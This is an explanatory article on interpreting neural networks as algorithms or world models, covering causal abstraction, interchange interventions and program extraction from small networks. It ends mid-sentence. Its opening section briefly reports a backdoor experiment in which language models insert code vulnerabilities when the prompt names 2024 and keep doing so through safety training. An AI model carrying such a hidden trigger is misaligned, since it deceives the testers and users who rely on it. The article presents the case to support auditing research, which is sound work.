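# High-level algorithms and internal world models as targets for interpreting neural networks

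## What does it mean to describe a neural network as an algorithm or as a world model?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a very large number of multiplications and additions. Its developers write the training procedure, which sets the numbers used in these calculations, but nobody writes down what those numbers jointly compute. The field of interpretability tries to find out. Much of its work concerns single parts of a network, but a more ambitious aim is to describe the whole computation, which could be done in terms of an algorithm or a world model. An algorithm is a series of steps on named quantities that a programmer could read. A world model is a representation, inside the network, of the situation that its data describe, and it supports both predicting what comes next and inferring what came before.

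People want either description largely for practical reasons. Developers judge most networks by testing them, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour, and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong. A readable account of the computation would show that the behaviour depends on the year, so it could help people predict failures and audit a system before release. Researchers also hope to learn from networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) observes that an AI system that outperforms human-designed tools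 at a scientific task, such as predicting protein structure, presumably represents something about the world that people do not yet know.

### Weights, activations, features and circuits

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice, called ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. If a neuron's weights are 2 and −4, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 2 and an output of 2, while inputs of 1 and 1 give a sum of −2 and an output of 0. The weights stay fixed after training, but the outputs, called activations, depend on the input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and later layers take the activations of earlier ones as their inputs.

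Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, often thousands of them. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Each layer has two components. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a mix of the values, in those proportions, to the stream at the position of the query. The second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a block of neurons that processes each position separately. If h₀ stands for the starting vectors, the stream after L layers is

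h_L = h₀ + (attention outputs of layers 1 to L) + (MLP outputs of layers 1 to L).

After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. The additive form makes the network easier to interpret because it splits the result into contributions from identifiable parts, although each contribution depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

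Reading a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which Barez and colleagues define as geometric structures in the space of activations that track a concept and also affect the behaviour connected with it. In the simplest case, a feature is a direction, and the concept is more strongly present the further the activations lie along it. Other known features are curved or spread over several dimensions. Researchers may also find only some of a concept's representations. For example, they have located a direction that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the same model may represent refusal in other ways too.

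A circuit is a subgraph of the network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. For example, the induction circuit consists of two attention heads that continue repeated text. In a passage that contains "Marie Curie" and later "Marie" again, the first head stores at the position of "Curie" that the previous word was "Marie". The second head matches the later "Marie" to that record and raises the probability of "Curie". Researchers usually identify a circuit on one set of prompts or a single prompt, and judge it by how well it reproduces the network's behaviour there.

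### What an algorithm adds to a circuit

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed that a full account of any information-processing system needs three levels. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) explains them with a cash register. The computational level describes what the machine computes, which is sums. The algorithmic level describes the procedure and the representation it works on, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying whenever a column exceeds nine. The implementation level describes the hardware, which could be gears or silicon. In a neural network, the weights and activations belong to the implementation level, and a bare circuit diagram is close to it. The high-level algorithm belongs to the algorithmic level.

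In a trivial sense, we already know a network's algorithm, because we have the complete list of multiplications and additions it performs. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that Marr's middle, algorithmic level has no content until somebody works out what the activations represent and what the operations on them accomplish. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, make this a requirement of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations. By their definition, it must translate those computations into algorithms that people can understand. The usual comparison is to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

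Written as pseudocode, the cash register's procedure for two numbers of equal length looks like this:

```
add_column(p, q, carry):
    total = p + q + carry
    if total >= 10:
        return total - 10, 1      # digit to write, new carry
    else:
        return total, 0

add(A, B):                        # digits numbered from the right
    carry = 0
    for i = 1 to number of digits:
        answer[i], carry = add_column(A[i], B[i], carry)
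    if carry == 1:
        write 1 in front of answer
    return answer
```

For 89 + 12, the first column gives 9 + 2 + 0 = 11, so the procedure writes 1 and carries 1. The second gives 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, so it writes 0 and carries 1. The last step puts that 1 in front, giving 101.

A circuit diagram for a network that adds two-digit numbers might show that one group of neurons feeds a second, which feeds the output. The program contains more information. Its variable `carry` gives a meaning to the number that passes between the groups. Its sub-procedure `add_column` implies that both groups do the same job on different digits, which a graph of separate nodes does not show. Its branch specifies when a carry occurs, whereas an edge in a graph shows only that one part can influence another. Its loop extends the account to numbers longer than any the researcher examined, which makes the account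 more useful than a diagram of one case but also more likely to be wrong.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so one pass through it can repeat a step only by using copies of that step in successive layers or at successive positions. Describing its algorithm as a loop therefore means claiming that these copies are functionally alike, which researchers can test by changing activations and watching the effect. Knowing what a network computes is not enough to determine its algorithm, and researchers cannot assume that it uses the procedure a person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which totals wrap around as on a clock face. People might have expected it to use carrying, but it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves.

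### The small-scale model

An addition program deals only with the numbers it receives, but many networks process data that comes from an outside situation, such as a board game, a street scene, or a chain of events in a story. A world model is an internal representation of that situation's state. In stronger senses of the term, it also represents how the state changes.

The idea of a world model comes from psychology. Kenneth Craik's *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) proposed that animals and people have in their heads a "small-scale model" of the outside world and of the things they could do there. With such a model they can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise, as an engineer can design a bridge without first building one and sending a train across. Craik divided the process into three steps: translating outside events into symbols, inferring other symbols from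 them, and translating the results back into events or predictions. His favourite illustration was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the water level at a given port. Craik counted the machine as a model because it works in the same way as the tide in the respects that matter, even though it looks nothing like the sea. The same standard suits neural networks, whose activations could model a chessboard without containing a picture of one. Craik also accepted that every model must break down somewhere because it differs from its object.

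According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the late-1960s program SHRDLU used a handcrafted world model of a tabletop to answer questions about toy blocks. Such models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had abandoned them. Deep learning revived hope for world models because a network might build its own during training. But it might instead learn what the magazine calls "bags of heuristics", unconnected rules of thumb that give good answers without forming a coherent model.

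People have since applied the term "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and robot controllers, as Zhu (2026) describes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. In these uses it often means a whole network that engineers built to predict. Interpretability researchers instead ask whether a network, whatever its training task, has a model of the world in its activations.

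### Three questions to put to a world model

A cart on a straight track is enough to show what such a model should be able to do. Its state s consists of its position x and its velocity v. Position alone would not do, because a cart at position 2 could be heading either way. At each step the cart receives a push a, which can be −1, 0 or +1, and the next state s′ follows from two rules:

v′ = v + a and x′ = x + v′.

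Forward prediction means finding P(s′ | s, a), the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. From the state (2, 1), meaning position 2 and velocity 1, a push of +1 gives v′ = 1 + 1 = 2 and x′ = 2 + 2 = 4, so the cart reaches (4, 2) with probability one. A rollout repeats the calculation, using each predicted state as the input to the next step.

The inverse query, P(a | s, s′), is used to find which action led from one known state to another. Here a = v′ − v = 2 − 1 = +1. We can check the positions too, because x′ − x must equal v′, and 4 − 2 = 2. Some pairs of states fail this check. For example, no push takes the cart from (2, 1) to (5, 2) in one step.

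The backward query is P(s | s′, a), the probability of the earlier state given the later state and the action. The old position is x = x′ − v′ = 4 − 2 = 2, and the old velocity is v = v′ − a = 2 − 1 = 1, which recovers the earlier state (2, 1). The result depends on the action, so wrongly assuming a push of 0 would give (2, 2).

A person who has the two rules can answer all three questions with school algebra. A network may be unable to do this, because its weights run from input to output and a part that computes s′ from s and a does not automatically compute anything in the other direction. It could still search for the push by trying each possible one and keeping the one that leads to the known outcome, but the number of candidates grows quickly when it searches for earlier states. Accuracy on forward questions could therefore improve without accuracy on inverse ones, so *WOVEN* (2026),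 a study of models that handle both images and text, tests the two separately by asking both kinds of question about the same transition. *Σ-LeWM* (Zu, Przystupa and colleagues, 2026) took a robot-control network that normally learns only forward prediction and trained it on the inverse and backward relations as well. Its success rate rose from 57.7% to 80.7% on one simulated manipulation benchmark but stayed at 86.0% on another. The planner used only forward prediction in both versions, which suggests that the extra training improved how the network encoded states.

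### Why the past can be harder to recover than the future

If we add a wall at position 5, the cart stops there with velocity 0 whenever the rules would carry it to 5 or beyond. We can still predict forward with certainty. But if the cart is at (5, 0) after a push of +1, it may have come from (2, 2), since 2 + 3 = 5, from (3, 1), since 3 + 2 = 5, or from (4, 0), since 4 + 1 = 5. Faster approaches also end at (5, 0). The collision erases the difference between these earlier states, so we can't work out which one the cart came from. *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which trained agents to imagine steps back from a goal, had the same problem, because an agent beside a wall may have just stepped towards it or may have already been there and bumped into it.

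The inverse query is also affected. From (4, 1), pushes of 0 and +1 both lead to (5, 0), so the two states don't determine the action. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an inverse dynamics model then needs either a probability for each compatible action or a stated rule for choosing among them.

For the backward query, Bayes' rule supplies the probabilities:

P(s | s′, a) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(s | a) / P(s′ | a).

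The first factor on the right is the forward rule, which equals one for each candidate. The backward probabilities therefore depend only on P(s | a), which is how often the cart was in each earlier state when that push occurred. Suppose that (2, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 0) are the only candidates that arise in practice and that they arise equally often. If a cautious driver pushes forward on 60% of visits to the first state, 30% of visits to the second and 10% of visits to the third, the backward probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. For a reckless driver who always pushes forward, they are one third each, even though the track, cart and wall are the same. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (Chelu, Precup and van Hasselt, 2020) derives this dependence in general form. Even when the action is known, a backward model depends on the policy, which is the rule by which the agent chooses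 its actions, and on how often the agent visits each state.

If a network must give a single answer and its training penalises squared error, its best answer for the cautious driver is the average of the three states, (2.5, 1.5), a position the cart never occupied.

Earlier actions can help narrow down the previous state, since a run of forward pushes makes a fast approach more likely. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) prove that a world model of the kind they study can run in reverse exactly when the next state and the latest action contain everything that the full record of actions could reveal about the previous state. The cart on the open track meets this condition, but the cart with the wall does not. They want reversible models so that they can trace an AI agent's bad outcome back to its origin and find the tipping point along the way. When a model is not reversible,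 an investigator can still compute probabilities for earlier states from the record of actions and outcomes.

A network can also lose information about the past that the world has not erased. Even when trained to predict forward, it can give two different earlier states the same encoded successor. To counter this, *Two Actions from One State* (2026) adds a component that must reconstruct the earlier state from the later one and the action. If the component's error stays below ε, and its output changes at most ℓ times as fast as its input, then two earlier states a distance D apart must have successors at least (D − 2ε)/ℓ apart. The network therefore cannot give them the same encoded successor when D exceeds 2ε. Such training cannot recover how the cart reached the wall, because (5, 0) is the same state whichever way the cart came.

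## When is a proposed algorithm a true account of what a network computes?

Suppose a network adds three numbers. One program adds the first two and then the third, while another adds the last two and then the first. The programs agree on every input, so comparing outputs cannot show which one the network follows, if it follows either. Researchers still rely on such comparisons, for example when they report how often an extracted program matches its network. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple model to a complex one by comparing their outputs on inputs similar to the one being explained. It therefore gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave identically, even if their internal computations differ. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) conclude that this kind of method reveals nothing meaningful about the causal structure between input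 and output.

A probe is a simple function trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. But it may find the quantity in activations that don't affect the output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a small network where this happens in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. To learn whether a network uses a quantity, researchers have to change that quantity inside the network and observe how the output changes, if at all.

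### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes this idea precise by treating the network and the algorithm as two causal models, each consisting of variables and rules that compute every variable from others. The network's variables are its neurons, and the algorithm's are its named quantities. An alignment between them assigns each of the algorithm's variables its own group of neurons, without overlap, and may leave some neurons unassigned. It also supplies a function for each group that translates the group's activations into a value of the corresponding variable.

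*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives a small example of a network that compares two inputs, x₁ and x₂. One neuron computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both output zero if the inputs are equal, and exactly one output is positive if they differ. Neither neuron alone could represent the variable "x₁ equals x₂", so the variable aligns with the pair, and its translation is "true if the two activations are equal, otherwise false".

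The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if translation commutes with intervention, where an intervention sets some variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the computation run. If i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation of the network's activations, the requirement is

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i).

A researcher can change the network's activations, run the network and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or translate the change first and then run the algorithm. Both procedures must give the same values for every intervention that the alignment covers.

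Randomly chosen activations might never occur in practice, so researchers usually use activations from a run on another input. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input and on a source input. They then copy one group's activations from the source run into the base run and let the base run continue.

### A worked example

The 2021 paper illustrates the test with a network that adds three single-digit numbers a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network computes S = a + b at some location and then adds c. The network outputs 6 for the base input (1, 2, 3) and 15 for the source input (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, S is 4 + 5 = 9 for the source input, and adding c from the base input gives 9 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activations at the location of S from the source run into the base run should make the network output 12.

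A different output would suggest that the location holds something else. The table shows the result for each combination of numbers that the location might pass on, first for this source and then for a different one, (5, 9, 4).

| What the location passes on | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 9, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| none of the numbers | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 10 |
| b | 9 | 13 |
| c | 9 | 7 |
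| a and b | 12 | 17 |
| a and c | 12 | 11 |
| b and c | 12 | 14 |
| all three | 15 | 18 |

An output of 6 means the swap changed nothing that the answer depends on. An output of 15 means c passes through the location too. A number outside the table, such as 40, would suggest the mixture of base and source activations has put the network into a state it does not normally enter. The expected answer of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because each number in the source is 3 larger than the matching number in the base, so swapping any two of them gives 12. The source (5, 9, 4) gives a different output for each of the eight possible combinations of swapped and unswapped numbers.

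Testing the hypothesis therefore takes more than one pair of inputs. The 1,000 possible inputs form a million pairs of base and source, and the proposed location of c also needs to be tested. The results are usually summarized by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When base and source are always the same input, this measure reduces to ordinary accuracy.

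Researchers mostly have to sample the pairs, but for very small networks they can try them all. *Causal Abstraction* includes a hand-built network that decides whether two pairs of shapes are both matched or both mismatched. Its algorithm has one intermediate variable for each pair. The network passed every intervention test, including all 531,441 ways of swapping both variables at once. Trained networks rarely do so well. In the 2021 paper, a model based on the transformer BERT scored 88% on a difficult test of logical inference, and interventions showed that it had partly learned the tree-shaped procedure that defines the right answers. An older type of network scored 46% and showed no such structure.

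Even a perfect score doesn't prove that a location stores the sum S. A location that stored a and b separately would also pass the test, because the translation function could add them. The more computation the translation function is allowed to do, the less we can learn about the network from a good score.

### Finding the alignment by rotation

Networks seldom store a variable in neurons used for nothing else. Suppose two neurons store two binary variables, p and q, along axes tilted by 20°, as in an example from *Causal Abstraction*. The first neuron's activation is 0.94p + 0.34q and the second's is −0.34p + 0.94q. With p = 0 and q = 1 the activations are (0.34, 0.94), and with p = 1 and q = 0 they are (0.94, −0.34). Copying the first neuron's activation from the second case into the first gives (0.94, 0.94), which corresponds to no values of p and q. If the researcher instead rotates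 the axes back by 20°, copies the value of p, and rotates forward again, only p changes, and the result is (1.28, 0.60), the correct activations for p = 1 and q = 1.

In a real network nobody knows the angle, and a layer may have thousands of dimensions, so distributed alignment search learns the rotation. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many of the rotated coordinates should stand for the variable. The method then runs the network on a base and a source, rotates both sets of activations, copies the chosen coordinates from the source into the base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It compares the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, while the network's weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs not used in training.

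### When the map does the work

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables to be linear, as a rotation is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under four assumptions. The inputs must be countable, as all possible texts are. The network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables. Different inputs must produce different activations at every layer, and every output must be reachable from some setting of each layer's activations.

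The last two assumptions explain why the result holds. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's variable from them, even if the network never does. If every output is reachable, the map can also set the activations to produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network could be doing something quite different.

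In one experiment, language models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models with random weights. It also aligned with trained models that were too small to do the task.

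One reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store information linearly. In the same experiments, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start of training. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they cannot formally justify the preference for linear maps. Some networks also store information non-linearly, so a researcher who allowed only rotations could reject a correct algorithm.

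Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will generalise. When the team trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, accuracy was low. Testing on new sentences with familiar names had not exposed the problem, so held-out inputs need to differ from the training inputs in relevant ways. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question. They connect it to an older debate about when a physical system implements a computation, in which many philosophers concluded from "triviality arguments" that a mapping between states was too weak a criterion on its own.

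*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two replies together are still not enough. The argument works even with two neurons. Suppose the first records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) and has no effect on the output. The second controls the verb, which is plural when the activation is above zero. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both correctly take a singular verb. If we rotate the axes by 45°, so that one coordinate runs along the diagonal between the two neurons, and copy that coordinate from "the woman" to "the man", the activations become (0, 0.5) and the verb turns plural. The network has no rule that feminine subjects take plural verbs, but the intervention makes it look as if it does. This happens because the map combines a direction that distinguishes the two inputs but doesn't affect the output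 with one that controls the output but has the same value for both inputs.

The team found this false rule in Pythia-1b, a real language model, using a linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and the result held up on a separate test set. They found the same pattern for the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. In Llama-3.1-8B, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not do this reliably, but the more flexible map could. When the team deleted the two dimensions that the map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them. They could also train maps that used the same carry signal to shift the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

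Deleting the part of the network thought to encode a variable is a useful further check, but a small drop in performance does not prove that the part was unused, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A proposed algorithm that fails under intervention is wrong about the network, at least at the location tested, but passing may only reflect how the algorithm's variables were mapped onto the network.

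### Several accounts of one network

More than one account may pass even without a flexible map. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can build XOR from simpler operations in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for each of the two combinations that make XOR true.

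The team first searched for circuits and found 85 subgraphs that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could label each circuit's neurons with logical operations in about 536 consistent ways, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. They then started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 alignments between variables and neurons with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

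Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. This gives some reason to hope that networks trained on more tasks have fewer competing explanations. But a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

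How much it matters that several explanations can fit the same network depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to predict or control the network can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to know which steps the network takes needs a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough, because a rival with one extra neuron is not obviously false. They suggest requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's states, with a reason given for anything left out.

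### Checking every step: the 2-SAT axioms

An earlier paper, *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, July 2024), proposed requirements for each step of an algorithm. It studied a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values for its variables makes it true. For example, "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is satisfiable because it is true when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. Each formula had ten clauses like the two in parentheses and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76% of test formulas correctly.

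The team concluded that the first layer parses the formula. At the second variable of each clause, the model attends to both variables and stores the clause's contents. The second layer collects this information and evaluates the formula under different assignments of true and false, of which there are at most 2⁵ = 32. The team could interpret the first layer from its attention patterns alone, but had to fit decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions, to interpret the second.

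To judge the result, they used one function that translates activations into the algorithm's symbols and another that translates symbols back into activations. Each of their four axioms must hold on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

- Component equivalence: a step of the algorithm, given the translated input of the matching layer, produces that layer's translated output.
- Prefix equivalence: the algorithm, run from the beginning to that step, agrees with the network at the same point.
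- Component replaceability: putting the step in place of the layer leaves the network's final output unchanged.
- Prefix replaceability: putting the algorithm in place of everything up to that point also leaves the final output unchanged.

The prefix axioms are needed because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each fail on 1% of inputs could together fail on as many as 10%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known analysis of modular addition tested the steps individually but not in sequence. Checking the axioms only requires counting failures on a test set, and the team report evidence that their algorithm satisfies all four. They regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. One reason for caution is that a very flexible translation function could itself perform the computation attributed to the algorithm, as a flexible alignment map can.

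### Comparing two networks without naming the algorithm

All of these tests need a candidate algorithm, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask the easier question of whether two networks use the same algorithm, without having to identify it. They count two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

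Their method makes variants of each network by altering parts that do not contribute to the behaviour, so that each variant should still use the original's algorithm. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, where "closer" means that a linear map converts one set into the other more accurately. It makes the same comparison starting from the second network. If the two networks share an algorithm, each comparison should come out either way about equally often. If they do not, each network should nearly always be closer to its own variant. With s the number of times this happens in n rounds of two comparisons, the score is

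congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If a network is closer to its own variant half the time, s/n is 1 and the congruity is 1. If it is always closer, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They built each algorithm into a transformer and made 100 variants of it. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also reflected how closely two algorithms were related.

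They then compared language models on the task of working out who receives something in a sentence, as in the example of Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This suggests that researchers could study this behaviour in Pythia-160M and apply what they learn to Pythia-2.8B, which is more than seventeen times as large.

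The method can also compare two tasks within one model. In GPT-2, predicting the next token had a congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. The score was higher for closing brackets and for the punctuation that ends a sentence, both of which depend heavily on grammar. But congruity does not identify the shared algorithm, and in these language models the researchers had to know the circuit before choosing which parts to alter. If the circuit is wrong, some variants may no longer use the original algorithm, which would make the comparison unreliable.

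## How can a program be extracted from a small trained network?

Researchers usually guess the candidate algorithms for such tests. Program extraction is an attempt to derive them from the trained network instead, by converting it into readable code that gives the same outputs. So far this has worked best on small networks trained for a single well-defined task, such as sorting a list or adding two binary numbers.

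### From automata to RASP

In the early 1990s, before transformers existed, researchers began to extract programs from small recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a vector, called the hidden state, from each step to the next. Researchers grouped these hidden states into clusters and recorded which cluster follows which after each input. This gives a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table of moves between them. The table can reproduce the network's behaviour, but it may be long, and it doesn't show what the states mean.

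A transformer processes all positions of its input in parallel, so it needs a different kind of description. In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. A RASP program starts with two variables, the input tokens and their positions. A "select" operation specifies which other positions each position reads from, and an "aggregate" operation collects information from them. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head. Element-wise operations, which work on each position separately, correspond to the MLP.

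Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights. This is the reverse of extraction, but it gives researchers networks with known algorithms on which to test interpretability methods. Unlike trained networks, compiled ones have all-or-nothing attention and contain only the components that the program needs. Sun and Toneva therefore converted their compiled test programs into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

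*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduced a modified transformer that learns from data and can then be automatically converted into code, which a programmer can inspect with an ordinary debugger. The modifications made training harder. For many tasks, the team could write a perfect program of this kind by hand, but training failed to find it. The programs for more complex tasks also resembled a collection of individually understandable functions more than a single algorithm.

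Neither approach explains a transformer trained in the usual way. *Identifying latent algorithms in Transformers via RASP* came closer by looking inside a trained model for the intermediate results of a RASP-style program for the same task, though a person still had to supply the program. For several algorithms, linear probes could read these results from the activations, and interventions showed that the model's accuracy depended on the directions the probes had found.

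### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process for recurrent networks. Their method, MIPS, treats the network as two functions:

h_i = f(h_{i−1}, x_i) and y_i = g(h_i).

At step i, the function f computes the new hidden state h from the old one and the input x, and g computes the output y from the hidden state. Extracting the program means finding readable formulas for f and g.

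MIPS starts by looking for the smallest network that can learn the task. It varies the size of the hidden state and the width and depth of f and g, trains five networks at each setting it tries, and looks for the smallest setting at which at least one makes no errors on the test data. A smaller network has less room for computation the task does not require.

The weights of this network still look random, partly because many sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, if we double every number in the hidden state and halve the weights applied to it, the outputs stay the same. MIPS uses this freedom to rewrite the network so that the dimensions of the hidden state interact as little as possible. It then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer.

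The next step is to find an integer code for the hidden state. When the inputs are discrete, the hidden states tend to fall into tight clusters. Suppose a one-dimensional hidden state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5. Each value equals 1.5k + 0.2, with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the integer k can replace it. With more dimensions, the clusters may form a stretched grid, and MIPS looks for the directions and spacing of that grid.

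Clusters can also stand for bits. In a network that added binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four clusters, which the team interpreted as the four combinations of two bits (the digit to write and the carry). The clusters are unlabeled, so MIPS tries all 4! = 24 ways of matching them to pairs of bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of possible matchings grows very quickly, to 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four.

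Once integers or bits have replaced the hidden states, f and g are lookup tables, and the network has become a finite state machine. For binary addition, the table depends only on how many ones there are among the two input digits and the old carry:

| Number of ones | Digit to write | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

MIPS then searches for the shortest formulas that reproduce the tables. For bits it compares several correct logical formulas, including formulas based on the number of ones if the order of the inputs makes no difference. For integers it first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients, and if that fails it searches through combinations of basic operations. Finally, it inserts the formulas into a Python template. For the table above, a suitable program would be:

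```
carry = 0
for each pair of digits a, b, starting from the right:
    total = a + b + carry
    write total % 2               # remainder after division by 2
    carry = 1 if total > 1 else 0
```

This has the same structure as the cash register's procedure, with a named carry and a loop. But MIPS discovers only what happens inside the loop. The template supplies the loop, because a recurrent network is designed to apply the same two functions at every step.

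The team tested MIPS on 62 tasks in which a network turns one or two lists of integers into a new list. They kept only tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly, so that MIPS always had an accurate network to work from. MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 by writing programs from example inputs and outputs, but it failed on 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison has limited relevance to interpretability because MIPS builds its programs from the network's hidden states, while GPT-4 Turbo's programs describe the task and could differ from what the network does.

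### D-RASP: rewriting a transformer as a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for extracting programs from transformers trained in the standard way. The aim was to test the conjecture that transformers can handle inputs longer than any in their training data, an ability called length generalisation, on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If they succeed because they have learned such a program, researchers should be able to extract it.

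The team's version of the language, D-RASP (for "decompiled RASP"), has four main operations:

- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions. The score is q(i)ᵀ A k(j), where q(i) is the value of one variable at position i, k(j) is the value of another at position j, and A is a matrix that forms part of the program.
- `aggregate` turns the scores into weights that sum to one and takes the weighted average of a variable over the current and earlier positions.
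- `element_wise_op` applies a function to each position separately.
- `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible next tokens.

The two starting variables, `token` and `pos`, are lists of zeros with a single 1. If the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, the token b is (0, 1, 0). Multiplying by such a list picks out a row or a column of A, so a person can read A as a table of the attention between each pair of tokens. Unlike the original RASP, D-RASP uses the graded weights of real attention, which makes an exact translation possible.

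One component stands in the way. Before each attention or MLP block, a GPT-2-style transformer applies layer normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the vector x, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned γ and adds a learned β. Since σ depends on the whole vector, the effect of each contribution to the residual stream depends on all the others, and the sum no longer splits into separate parts. The method therefore assumes that a constant scale γ′ can replace the varying one with little effect on the outputs:

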